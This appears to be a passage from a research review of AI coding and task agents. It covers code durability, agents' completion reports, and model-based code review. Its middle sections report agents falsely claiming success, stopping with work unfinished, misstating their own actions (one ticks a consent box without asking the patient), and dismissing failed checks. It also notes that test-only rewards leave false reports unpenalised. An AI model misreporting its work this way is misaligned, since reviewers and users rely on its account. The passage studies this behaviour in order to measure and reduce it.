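In the first row, Devin's code appears far more durable than people's, largely because the human code included files that projects replace wholesale, such as copies of outside code and files generated by a program. Human pull requests contributed nearly all the lines in such files, and most of those lines came from a single file. Once Rahman and colleagues removed these files, the share of human lines that later changed fell from 46.5% to 25.0%.

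The next difference comes from one enormous pull request. It added 36,537 lines, about 42% of all Devin's code in the dataset, and hardly any of them changed afterwards. Devin's five largest pull requests hold about half of its lines, and only 5.5% of those lines changed, compared with 37.5% in its other 407 pull requests. The average over all its lines is therefore

$0.502 \times 5.5\% + 0.498 \times 37.5\% \approx 21.4\%$

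which is below the human figure of 25.0%, although most of Devin's lines outside those five pull requests changed at a much higher rate. Counting every line equally gives the amount of code that a project has to revisit. Counting every pull request equally gives a better idea of what to expect from the next one. Both are reasonable questions, but they have different answers.

Survival results also depend on how researchers track each line of code. Some check whether the line is still at its original line number. Adding an import at the top of a file moves every line below it down by one, and this method can record them all as changed. Rahman and colleagues checked a sample of the reported changes by hand and found that only 36% were real.

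How statistical uncertainty is calculated has an even larger effect. A single commit can rewrite hundreds of lines, so lines from one project aren't independent observations. Treating them as independent makes the confidence intervals for Devin about 50 times too narrow. Devin's code then appears to change sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across projects. When the analyses account for the dependence within projects, the difference appears in only 3, no more than Rahman and colleagues found after shuffling the labels at random. When they compared Devin's code only with human code in the same project, they found no difference in any analysis.

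The reanalysis also casts some doubt on Xia and Miller's finding about bug fixes. When Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, they too found no clear overall difference in survival, but the result for corrective work depended on how they classified commits. Many studies classify commits by searching their messages for keywords, which is easy to get wrong. In an earlier study, one version of the keyword search used "auth" to find work on authentication. It also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits, which made agents' code appear to need far more preventive maintenance.

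In the reanalysis, keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels, with a kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Language models scored about 0.7, which is roughly the level of agreement between two people. Xia and Miller used keywords first and a language model for unclear cases, and reported a kappa of 0.94 on a check of 100 commits. Their classification may have been sound for their data, but the higher rate of bug fixes needs confirmation with a method that doesn't rely on keywords.

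Survival would be a flawed measure of quality even if it could be measured exactly. Code can go unchanged because it works well or because nobody uses it, and people often change good code to add a feature. Some changes are trivial. In one project, a single commit made to satisfy the style checker was the first to alter 128 of Devin's lines, and 111 of those changes affected only names, values or formatting. Such changes made up 14% of the modifications to Devin's code that Rahman and colleagues could classify, compared with 6% for people's code, which is a small but direct sign that somebody had to tidy Devin's work after merging it.

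### What the records leave out

Kraishan suggests that people may give agents small, well-specified tasks, which would make agents' code look more reliable than it would be on a typical task. Agents also differ in which projects they work on. Only 10 of the 215 projects in Rahman and colleagues' study contain code from both Devin and a supervised agent, so comparing the two partly means comparing different projects.

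Survival studies also cover only code that a project has accepted. In Kraishan's data, projects merged 43% of Copilot's pull requests and 76% of those written by people. The merged Copilot code had therefore passed a stricter selection, which alone could make it last longer, even if Copilot's average submission was worse.

People sometimes write part or nearly all of the code in merged agent pull requests. Rahman and colleagues describe an audit of 325 such pull requests in which 67% were the agent's work, 22% contained substantive changes by both the agent and a person, and 6% were essentially a person's work. Records of merged code therefore measure what a person and an agent produce together, after review and correction. That result matters to a project, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if the person stopped checking.

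The human side of the comparison contains AI-written code too. In a check of 200 supposedly human pull requests, Rahman and colleagues estimated that 5.5% showed visible signs of an AI tool that the dataset had missed. A developer who uses an agent locally and commits the result under their own name may leave no trace at all. If a share $c$ of the "human" code really came from agents, and it behaves like other agent code, then

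$\text{observed difference} = (1-c) \times \text{true difference}$

Hidden AI use in work counted as human makes agents and people look more alike than they are. The effect hardly matters at 5.5%, but if the real share were 30%, Xia and Miller's difference of 1.3 percentage points in bug fixes would correspond to a true difference of about 1.9. The problem will grow as more developers use agents without saying so.

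All of these records come from public projects, where anyone can open a pull request and the volunteers who review them may ignore it. Inside a company, colleagues usually agree on the work beforehand and somebody is paid to review it, so there may be fewer duplicate and abandoned changes. The merge and repair rates therefore may not carry over to company projects.

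## Agents that report success too early

A reviewer usually starts from the agent's own account of what it did, and may look less closely if the agent reports that the task is finished and the checks pass. When an agent runs unattended, there may be no reviewer at all. It therefore matters how often agents' reports of success are true.

Stopping early and overclaiming often go together, but an agent can do one without the other. For example, it might stop halfway and say so, or use all the time it has and then report success on broken work.

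### Three measures of a completion claim

Researchers count false reports in several ways, and the results can look very different:

- The overclaim rate is the share of failed attempts that the agent claims as successes.
- Claim accuracy is the share of the agent's success claims that are true.
- The unclaimed share is the share of successful attempts for which the agent doesn't claim success.

When an agent reports that its work is done, the user needs to know the claim accuracy. The overclaim rate is a better measure of the agent's reporting, because it covers only cases where a success claim would be false. The unclaimed share is also needed, because an agent could bring its overclaim rate to zero by never claiming success.

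*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recorded all the data required for these measures. Its agents write code to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, such as stacking three blocks or hanging a mug on a rack, with three attempts at each. The agent sees camera images and gets some feedback on the robot's movements. It can end an attempt with a command called `done`, which includes a yes-or-no claim of success. A hidden program checks the result, and the agent never sees the outcome of that check.

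| | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Claude Opus 5 in the reference harness | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes and failures | 55 and 20 | 37 and 38 | 34 and 41 |
| Overclaim rate | 3 of 20 (15%) | 13 of 38 (34%) | 11 of 41 (27%) |
| Claim accuracy | 54 of 57 (95%) | 36 of 49 (73%) | 30 of 41 (73%) |
| Unclaimed share | 1 of 55 (2%) | 1 of 37 (3%) | 4 of 34 (12%) |

With so few failures, several of them on the same tasks, chance could explain the difference between Astra's overclaim rate and Opus 5's.

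Some attempts ended without a claim because the agent reached a limit on tool calls or simulated time. These attempts lower the overclaim rate without making the agent's reports more reliable. Opus 5 had a lower overclaim rate in Claude Code than in the reference harness, but it reached one of these limits on more of its failed attempts (18 compared with 11). When it gave a verdict on a failed attempt, it was wrong 48% of the time in both harnesses. Astra was wrong in 3 of 17 such cases. Claude Sonnet 5 overclaimed only once in 75 attempts, but it made only five claims.

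Reports of failure were much more reliable than reports of success. The three configurations in the table reported failure 42 times and were right 40 times. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which agents build other agents, found a similar pattern. Nine final reports conflicted with the record of the run, and all nine were claims of completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with it. A reviewer short of time can usually believe an agent that says it failed, and spend the time checking claims of success.

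### Why agents that succeed more look more reliable

Claim accuracy depends on how often the agent succeeds as well as on how it reports. Let $s$ be the success rate, $c$ the share of successes the agent claims and $o$ the overclaim rate. Then

$\text{claim accuracy} = \dfrac{s\,c}{s\,c + (1-s)\,o}$

In the reference harness, Opus 5 succeeded on 49% of attempts. It claimed success on 97% of its successful attempts and 34% of its failed ones, which gave it a claim accuracy of 73%. If it had claimed success at the same rates but succeeded as often as Astra (73%), its claim accuracy would have been 89%. If Astra had kept its own claim rates but succeeded only as often as Opus 5, its claim accuracy would have been 86%. Astra's higher success rate therefore accounts for 8 to 15 points of the 21-point difference in their claim accuracy, depending on whether the success rate or the reporting is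 changed first.

Gemini 3.6 Flash is a more extreme case. It claimed success on 19 of its 60 failures (32%), about the same rate as Opus 5. But it succeeded only 15 times, so at most 44% of its success claims were true (15 of 34).

The overclaim rate also varies with the kind of task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the actual state of simulated customer-service systems and apps. In customer-service tasks where only the agent could act, agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of failures. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also change things, they did so in 3%. This may be because a customer working on the same problem can notice that it isn't fixed, though the tasks also differ in other ways. Coding agents that explicitly stated whether they had finished claimed success in 75.8% of failures. An overclaim rate from one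 benchmark is therefore a poor guide to another kind of work.

### Stopping with the case still open

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on administrative work. It has 47 simulated cases, based on real ones, in which the agent acts as an advocate for a patient and has to work out whom to contact and what each party needs. In one case, the agent has to find out which health plan will pay for a walker, get a prescription and order the walker from a supplier. The agent closes each case with a command called `finish`.

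In 1,053 of 1,974 runs, the agent didn't reach all the required outcomes. The agent ended 744 of those runs (71%) by calling `finish` with required work still open, and another 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. The agent had nearly always started the work before finishing early, since it took no action that could change the case in only 3% of the early finishes.

Reviewers then read each run's final summary without knowing the model or the result. They found 717 clear claims of completion, and 233 of them (32%) were false. Dividing by the number of runs gives rough values for the other two measures. Agents clearly claimed completion in about 22% of incomplete runs and didn't clearly claim it in about 47% of complete ones. Many summaries described both finished and unfinished work, and the first two reviewers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48), so these figures depend a good deal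 on how reviewers interpret ambiguous summaries.

Agents stopped early much more often than they clearly overclaimed. There were 744 early finishes and 233 clear false claims, so at least two-thirds of the early finishes came without one. In these runs the agent gave up or missed that work remained, but didn't plainly tell the user that the case was complete.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest claim accuracy (88%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 the lowest (30%). But an agent that claimed completion on every run would have a claim accuracy equal to its success rate. That baseline is about 82% for Opus 5, only 6 points below its actual claim accuracy, and 13.5% for Haiku 4.5, less than half its actual claim accuracy. These figures imply that Opus 5 was about 1.7 times as likely to claim completion after a success as after a failure, compared with about 2.7 times for Haiku 4.5. The ratios are rough, since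 Opus 5 had only 26 incomplete runs, but they don't suggest that Opus 5 was better at telling success from failure.

The benchmark also counts a claim of success as true if the run reached every required outcome, even if the agent broke a rule. Agents broke a rule in 28% of the complete runs, most often because the agent lacked a necessary permission. A stricter definition of success would make more of the claims false.

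### Early finishes in repository building

Ding, Long and colleagues (2025), in *NL2Repo-Bench*, gave agents an empty folder and a long description of a Python library, and asked them to write the whole library. The original project's tests then graded it. The researchers counted a run as stopping early if the agent called a finish command within 100 turns. The models are from 2025, so their rates are out of date:

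| Model | Finished within 100 turns | Never called finish | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 70 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 181 |

GPT-5 usually stopped to ask whether it should continue, and the library was left unfinished because nobody was there to answer. Asking for permission doesn't count as reporting success too early.

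The 100-turn rule says nothing about whether a claim was true. By this rule, Claude Sonnet 4 never stopped early. It called finish on about 102 of the 104 tasks, but only 5 of its libraries passed all the tests. If calling finish counts as claiming that the library is complete, about 97 of those claims were false. (That is a harsh standard, since a library fails if it misses a single hidden test.)

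Ding and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-Thinking stopped early because of a "hallucination of verification", in which the model concludes by reasoning that its code works instead of running it. They didn't test this hypothesis.

Some of their data fit the hypothesis. Qwen3-Thinking ran only one command for every 2.3 edits, the lowest rate of any model they compared. Qwen3-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, took three times as many turns. But GLM-4.6 ran commands almost as rarely as Qwen3-Thinking and still took twice as many turns, so a lack of testing can't be the whole explanation. The two Qwen models may also differ in other parts of their training. To test the hypothesis, researchers could run the same model at several reasoning settings and count how many of its final claims it had checked by running the code.

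BABA-Bench suggests that reducing reasoning isn't a general remedy. When Vasudevan and colleagues reduced it, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule fell from 29.8% to 10.6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 17.0% for Muse Spark 1.2.

### Reaching a goal and reporting it correctly

A benchmark with a single success score can't distinguish an agent that never turned on a lamp from one that turned it on and kept wandering around the house. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two scores. Its agents act in simulated homes, where they see only what is in front of them and aren't told whether an action worked, and they are supposed to end with a report. The first score is how often an agent reached the goal, and the second is how often it reached the goal and also reported it correctly.

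| Model | Reached the goal | Reached it and reported correctly | Reached goals without a correct report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 8% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 16% |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal almost equally often, but their scores differ by 19.7 points when a correct report is also required. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 of 1,000 episodes, but in 201 of those it ran out of steps without reporting, mostly because it was still moving around.

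Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite problem. It reported correctly on most of the goals it reached, but it gave a false report in 69.9% of all episodes, which would not show up in a review of only its successes.

Some tasks just required the agent to look at an object and report its state, such as whether it was open or closed. GPT-5.4 got this right only 72% of the time. Because these tasks involved no hard work to give up on, the errors show that agents can misreport a state even when they only have to observe it.

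Chen and colleagues also looked at how much progress ten of the models had made before falsely reporting success. In 65% to 88% of these cases, the agent had neither moved closer to the target nor changed anything relevant. The model may have misread the scene, or it may have reported success just to end the task, regardless of what it had seen. The researchers say their method can't distinguish between these explanations.

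In a further experiment, the agent received feedback after each action on whether it was too far from the object or its path was blocked. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of reaching goals rose by 13.9 points, and its score for correct reports rose almost as much. Claude Sonnet 4 worked for longer and its false reports fell by 23 points, but its correct reports rose by less than a point. GPT-5.4 still gave false reports in more than half of its episodes. The feedback mainly helped agents whose reports already matched what they had achieved.

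### Five causes of a false report

An agent may falsely claim success because it forgot a requirement, relied on a weak check, never saw a failure, tends to end runs early, or misstated what it did. These causes need different remedies, even though the final report may read the same in every case.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to let users choose a domain from a dropdown menu. The agent changed one form, built the program successfully and reported "All changes are in place". But the separate controls for adding and editing entries on the same page still used text boxes. Overstating how much of the work was complete, as the agent did here, was the most common problem in the study, with 110 claims. It's impossible to tell from the record whether the agent forgot the other controls or never found them.

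*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 terminal tasks that the model Kimi K3 failed and concluded that a reliable way to verify completion was missing. Agents can also lose track of a requirement when a harness shortens the record of a long run to save space, but that doesn't seem to explain most of these failures, because the harness shortened the record in only 1 of the benchmark's 63 tasks.

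An agent can stop too early because its own check was weak. In *DeployBench* (2026), agents set up the software that accompanies research papers. Of 181 failed runs, 102 ended because the agent chose to stop, and in 60 of those it reported success. GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro accounted for 32 of the 102. In all 32, the agent had run a real check first, but the check tested the wrong thing, was easier than the grader's or missed a requirement. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports that weak checking is also among the most common faults in failed terminal tasks, for both small and frontier models.

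A robot arm can complete every movement correctly and still drop the block out of the camera's view. In other cases, agents sometimes see the failure but explain it away. *Finding the Right Fit* describes three cases in which the agent noticed a discrepancy in its own checks and attributed it to a fault in its test, something it had already fixed, or behavior that existed before it started work. In all three, the grader later failed the work on the point the agent had dismissed.

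Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, the amount of text it can process at once. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* notes that this is sometimes called "context anxiety". Redwood Research suggested that training may also have encouraged agents to look successful. At the least, rewards based only on tests don't discourage false reports, because a failed attempt gets zero reward whether or not the agent admits the failure.

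Agents sometimes make false statements about their own actions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) asked agents to review a set of files, then compared their final reports with the files they had read. It counted an overclaim only if evidence in the agent's own context contradicted the report. A difficult task or a hidden test can't excuse such a statement, because the agent had the information it needed to report accurately. Agents that overclaimed were also more likely to miss defects planted in the files.

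*AgentSWE* describes a possible bookkeeping error. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both test cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run, so it had no test results for the version it delivered. In one BABA-Bench case, an agent ticked a box confirming that a patient had reviewed how to withdraw consent, without having asked the patient about this.

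Some of these causes are better evidence than others that agents lack quality judgment. A weak check is the clearest sign, because the agent has to decide what evidence would be good enough. A forgotten requirement or a false statement about an action points to a poor record of the run. An agent with excellent judgment of finished work could still make either mistake, or stop because it was running out of space.

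### How to tell the causes apart

Counting false claims, as CodeActionBench and BABA-Bench do, shows how often they occur but not why. To identify a cause, researchers need to change one condition or compare the report with some other record:

| Possible cause | A comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Forgotten requirement | The same task with and without a list of requirements in view |
| Weak check | The agent's last check against the grader's |
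| Unseen failure | The same task with and without feedback on each action |
| Tendency to end the run | The same unfinished work with different amounts of time or context left |
| False statement about an action | The report against the log of the run |

Comparing an agent's report with its log is the most direct of these methods because the log shows whether the agent did what it said, though not why it made the statement.

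In another experiment, Ding and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.5 see all the tests while it built the libraries. The average share of tests passed rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and the number of libraries that passed every test rose from 3 to 18. The tests could have helped because the agent's own checks had been too weak, but they also gave it more information about what to build. Even with the tests, 86 of the 104 libraries failed at least one, so better checks alone wouldn't have made every library pass.

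### Lists of remaining work

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, addresses projects too long for one session. According to a summary by mejba.me, one of the problems was that Claude declared the whole project finished far too early. In Anthropic's solution, an initial agent turns the user's request into a file of a couple of hundred features, each marked as passing or not. Later sessions then follow a routine:

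1. Read the progress log and the history of changes.
2. Run a basic check of the program.
3. Work on one feature.
4. Try the feature in a real browser, as a user would.
5. Mark it as passing and save the change.

The list makes it harder to forget a requirement, and the browser test is stricter than checking that the code builds. But the agent still decides when to mark a feature as passing, so the list can include features that were poorly checked or falsely marked as passing. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* says the approach enabled Claude to build production-quality web applications, though this doesn't show how much the list contributed.

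BABA-Bench comes closest to measuring an effect. Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a route, a sequence of steps verified to solve the case. The share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. The researchers conclude that these models mainly struggle to find the route. But a route also serves as a list of what remains to be done, so the experiment can't separate the effect of planning from that of knowing when to stop. A plain list of requirements would probably help less, because it wouldn't say how to meet them.

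The result is evidence against a fixed tendency to quit, at least for Gemini 3.7 Flash. All 87 of its incomplete runs without the route ended before the action limit, but it nearly always continued to the end when it had the route.

### Separate checkers and required evidence

In a 2026 post on harness design, Anthropic describes dividing long coding projects among an agent that plans, one that writes the code and one that evaluates it. The agent that wrote the code is then not the only one judging whether it is finished. How much this helps depends on how well the evaluator judges, and a language model that only reads a transcript can judge poorly.

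Advani tested how well five model judges spot false claims of success, using AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen run of the other kind. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. No judge scored above 0.65 on the customer-service tasks, partly because confident closing language misled them. A much simpler detector based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on those tasks and 0.95 on the app tasks. Advani recommends using such detectors to decide which runs to examine first. They need tuning for each kind of task and would probably get worse if a new model phrased its reports differently.

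A harness can also require evidence before it lets the agent stop. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes that the agent submit a certificate, which a conventional program checks against the task's requirements and a log that the agent can't alter. The run ends as complete only if the certificate passes. Like a test suite, this method covers only what a program can check.

The program's ability to refuse is probably important. BABA-Bench's `finish` command prompts the agent to link each claim to evidence, yet nearly a third of the clear completion claims were still false. An agent can give good evidence for all the work it did without mentioning what it left undone.

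*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested several remedies for a related problem. Agents received requests such as a reminder to pay the rent tomorrow. Some said they had set a reminder when they hadn't, or promised one they couldn't send. Four small open-weight models failed in one of these ways in 45.9% of responses when they had no tools and no information about their limits. A frontier model failed in 4.4%.

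Telling the small models what they could and couldn't do nearly halved their failures on requests they had no way to fulfill, but made no difference when they had a scheduling tool and failed to use it. Stronger instructions removed most failures, but the models then refused more requests they could have fulfilled. Checking each reply and rewriting the faulty ones removed more failures and caused fewer needless refusals.

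Stopping rules can also cause other errors. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), agents had to give an explicit marker when they finished. Only 1.6% of runs ended with a premature claim of completion, but 22.7% ended without the marker. A harness that relies on such a marker may treat finished work as unfinished, which raises the unclaimed share.

Fixes for this problem can also become unnecessary. To stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from finishing early near its context limit, Anthropic made its harness reset the context. Anthropic now cites the reset as an example of a fix based on an assumption that developers should keep questioning, because such assumptions can go out of date as models improve.

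## Whether agents can recognize good work and be trained to produce it

A separate reviewer, or a model that assigns rewards during training, can stop bad work only if it can tell bad work from good. Studies from 2025 and 2026 test how well language models do this, and a few try to use the ability to get better work. In these studies, models are better at applying a standard than at choosing one, and better at comparing two patches than at deciding whether a single patch is good enough.

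### How far model judges agree with engineers

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, compared a model's verdicts with those of engineers at Google. They took 115 patches for bugs that Google's automatic detectors had reported, mostly in C++. Every patch made the failing test pass. Three engineers labeled each patch valid or invalid on their own, then discussed the ones they disagreed about. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same patches, using a rubric for each bug that a model had drafted and engineers had corrected. The published rates convert to these counts:

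| | Engineers: valid (44) | Engineers: invalid (71) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: valid | 41 | 22 |
| Judge: invalid | 3 | 49 |

The judge was right in 49 of its 52 rejections, but 22 of the 63 patches it accepted were invalid. A project could use this judge to discard patches before a person reads them, but shouldn't let it merge any.

Some of these errors were on patches that people also found hard to judge, since the engineers had initially disagreed about 14 of the 22 invalid patches that the judge accepted. In a smaller trial, three engineers who each wrote their own rubric agreed poorly (a kappa of 0.31). Three other engineers who shared corrected rubrics agreed more closely (0.66).

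The judge's agreement with the engineers was 0.57 with the corrected rubrics but only 0.38 with the model's own drafts. The engineers had changed 44 of the 50 drafts, usually by deleting requirements that a good fix didn't have to meet. So people supplied much of the quality judgment, and the model mostly applied it. Using the same rubrics probably also raised the agreement between the engineers and the judge. The engineers were authors of the study and hadn't written the original code, so their verdicts aren't quite equivalent to those of maintainers.

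Other judges are too strict. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), a model graded 292 human-rated attempts to combine conflicting code changes. It accepted none that people had rejected, but it turned down about 35% of those they had approved. But when the same judge graded attempts by language models, it accepted four of the five that failed a simple check of the code's structure.

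### When the tests stand in for people

Expert verdicts are expensive, so researchers often check a judge against test results instead. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) did this for 7,291 patches that fifteen systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified. For each task, an agent explored the repository as it stood before the fix and wrote about ten yes-or-no criteria, weighted from 1 to 3. A second model, which saw only the issue and the patch, marked each criterion as met or not. The patch's score was the weighted share of criteria it met.

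When one patch for a task passed the tests and another failed, the passing one scored higher about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. But 17.9% of failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing patch, and 7.8% of passing patches scored no higher than the average failing one.

Gerek and colleagues say they have shown that the score agrees with the tests, but not that it measures how well a patch meets its requirements. They didn't check whether patches build and run, and only a few case studies support the claim that the criteria are fair and the verdicts correct. A judge that agreed perfectly with the tests would accept every patch that passed them, but in METR's review, maintainers wouldn't have merged roughly half of the patches that passed this benchmark's tests.

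The case studies include errors in both directions. One Django issue asked for a new default setting, and four of the submitted patches made the same effective change as the human fix and nothing else. The judge gave three of them 0.76 and the fourth 0.24. In another Django task, a patch passed the tests but broke the grouping of results when a programmer had asked for a particular order. The rubric included that requirement, and the judge marked it as unmet. (Most of the patch's very low score came from other criteria, some of them unfair.)

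The rubrics' integrity criteria cover faults such as weakened tests, unrelated edits and needless changes to public interfaces. On these criteria, patches that passed the tests outscored those that failed only 58% of the time, where chance is 50%. On each of the other three groups of criteria, the figure was 76% or 77%. If the judge is right about these faults, patches that go beyond their scope pass the tests nearly as often as patches that don't, so rewarding agents for passing tests would do little to discourage such patches. Ties pull the 58% toward chance, so the link may be somewhat stronger among patches whose scores differ.

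### Finding faults without a rubric

A reviewer in a real project has to work out what to look for. To test this, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced SWE-bench bugs back to the pull requests that introduced them and asked model reviewers to examine 174 of those pull requests. The best reviewers found the known bug in about a third of cases. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, using a harness that made them critique their own reviews, found nearly half of the high-severity bugs but only about a quarter of the medium-severity ones.

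A third may be no worse than people would do, because the projects had merged each of these pull requests with the bug in it. But the task may have been easier than ordinary review, because a model had first filtered out the bugs it classified as impossible to infer from the code, and the fixes had been public for years.

Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found only 8.1% of the bugs, yet model judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A team that looked only at whether its comments were useful would rate it highly.

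Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, looked at faults that human reviewers did notice. They turned 234 review comments into tests that fail on the original pull request and pass once somebody fixes the problem. Each tool reviewed the pull requests, and a coding agent revised the code using only the tool's comments:

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Human-raised issues fixed |
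|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 75 (32%) |
| Devin | 7.3 | 58 (25%) |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 54 (23%) |
| Codex | 1.8 | 47 (20%) |

Together, the four tools led to fixes for 97 of the issues (41%). Two annotators read a sample of 92 of the tools' other comments and rated 77 as useful. The rates were low mainly because the tools raised different points from the people.

An agent can also find a fault in a piece of work and still accept it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), models from the Claude 5.5 family reviewed plausible but wrong patches. At high effort, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches, and it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. When the reviewers rejected a patch, they usually had good grounds, since 216 of 232 rejections included a demonstration of the failure.

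Public records offer weaker evidence on what happens when agents review alone. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of agents' pull requests when only review agents had reviewed them, and 68.4% when only people had. The paper attributes the gap to noisy feedback from the review agents, but maintainers may have left the least promising pull requests to those agents.

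### Estimating success before, during and after the work

An agent deciding whether to stop has to judge its own work, usually with no other version to compare it with. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. For each task, one agent wrote a patch, and other agents built on the same model estimated the chance that the patch would pass the hidden tests. One saw only the issue and the repository, another followed the work in progress, and a third reviewed the finished patch. None could run the tests.

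AUROC in this table shows how well an agent's estimates separated successes from failures, with 0.5 no better than guessing:

| Model | Passed the tests | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three agents were far too confident, and reading the finished patch didn't help them tell successes from failures. If anything, the estimates made before any code existed were slightly better at this, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes the task hard. In one task, involving a browser's dark-mode setting, the first agent warned that success depended on knowing the exact name of a Chromium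 option, and gave the attempt a 45% chance. The reviewer saw a tidy patch and gave it an 82% chance, but it failed.

The agents that followed the work in progress became less confident of success as it went on. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through. But estimates fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so a harness that stopped runs when confidence dropped would stop some that would have succeeded as well as some that would have failed.

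GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro were both overconfident about every model's patches, so bias toward their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than other models' patches, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

Faulty tests explain part of the gap. OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks to be broken, so some of the patches that failed may have been good. Even if the patches for all the broken tasks were correct, the true success rates would be at most about 65%, 52% and 57%. The estimates would still be too high, although only slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. They would probably look worse if success meant writing a patch that a maintainer would merge. Newer models have since overtaken these and may estimate better.

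The AUROC scores are much lower than the 83% in Gerek and colleagues' study, but they come from a harder test. Gerek and colleagues compared patches for a single task, using a rubric, while Kaddour and colleagues' agents had to give patches scores that were comparable across tasks. Deciding when to stop is this harder kind of problem.

### Telling the agent what matters

The easiest remedy is to give agents better instructions. METR and Cognition both gave agents guidance on project standards, but neither ran the same agents without it, so their results don't show how much the guidance helped. SlopCodeBench compared agents with and without instructions to write cleaner code, and the instructions helped only in the early stages.

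Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs first, instead of asking it whether the patch was correct. The share of failing patches that it gave at least a 70% chance of being correct fell from 72% to 45%, and the cost of each review rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

In one case, a patch added a field to the list of data that Open Library, an online catalog, retrieves for each book. The ordinary reviewer thought the change looked complete and gave it 85%. The bug-hunting reviewer read further and saw that a later function would drop the new field before it reached the user. It gave the patch 25%, and the patch failed. The model was able to find the fault but looked for it only when instructed to.

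This pattern did not hold for every model. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on patches that passed and 12 on patches that failed, so they became lower without distinguishing good patches from bad any better. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 8 points on passing patches and 16 on failing ones, and Gemini 3 Pro's by 5 and 18. A better reviewer would also lower its estimates more on failing patches, but neither difference is statistically significant. Tests again determined which patches had succeeded.

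*VibeCheck* (Tabassum, Intesum and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies in which one model both writes and reviews the same kind of work. Three coding tools and a bare model wrote unit tests for 15 student projects, with instructions to focus on correctness, edge cases and failures. Each then graded the others' tests. The graders often found tests that ran properly but checked very little, for instance only that a function returned something.

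The rule against grading one's own work was meant to prevent bias, but all four graders ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the model was in effect reviewing itself. This makes the study weaker as an independent measure of quality but more interesting as a test of whether the model can recognize flawed work, because it criticized tests for faults it had just left in its own, even though the instructions had warned against those faults. How many of those criticisms a human tester would share is a separate question.

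### A round of feedback

While building their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a pull request and one human reviewer's comment, and asked it to revise the code. The revised code passed the test made from that comment in 234 of 481 cases (49%).

The true success rate may be higher, because many of the tests inspect the source text instead of running the program. In one pull request, the reviewer wanted a database field to have no length limit instead of a 200-character cap. The test checks for the name of the unlimited field type, so a revision that removed the cap another way would fail.

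The benchmark in the earlier table consists of the 234 issues that the agent fixed after a person pointed them out. When its only guidance was Claude Code's own review, the agent fixed 75 of them. Most of the other 159 probably went unfixed because Claude Code hadn't raised the person's objection in its review, or had raised it but suggested a weaker fix. In the database example, Claude Code noticed that 200 characters might be too few but proposed a higher limit.

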